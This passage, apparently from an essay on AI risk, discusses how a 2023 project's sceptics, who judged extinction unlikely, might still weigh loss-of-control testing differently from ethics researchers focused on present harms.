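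The 2023 project also did not bring the safety side together with the ethics side. Its sceptics were included because they thought extinction unlikely, whatever their views on discrimination or surveillance. Several considered their own low estimates worrying, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Such a person might support more loss-of-control tests than an ethics researcher who gave the same probability but thought people already suffering harm should come first. To learn whether that researcher and the institute's staff disagree on principle, someone would have to show both the budget and ask them about the grant as well as the risk.
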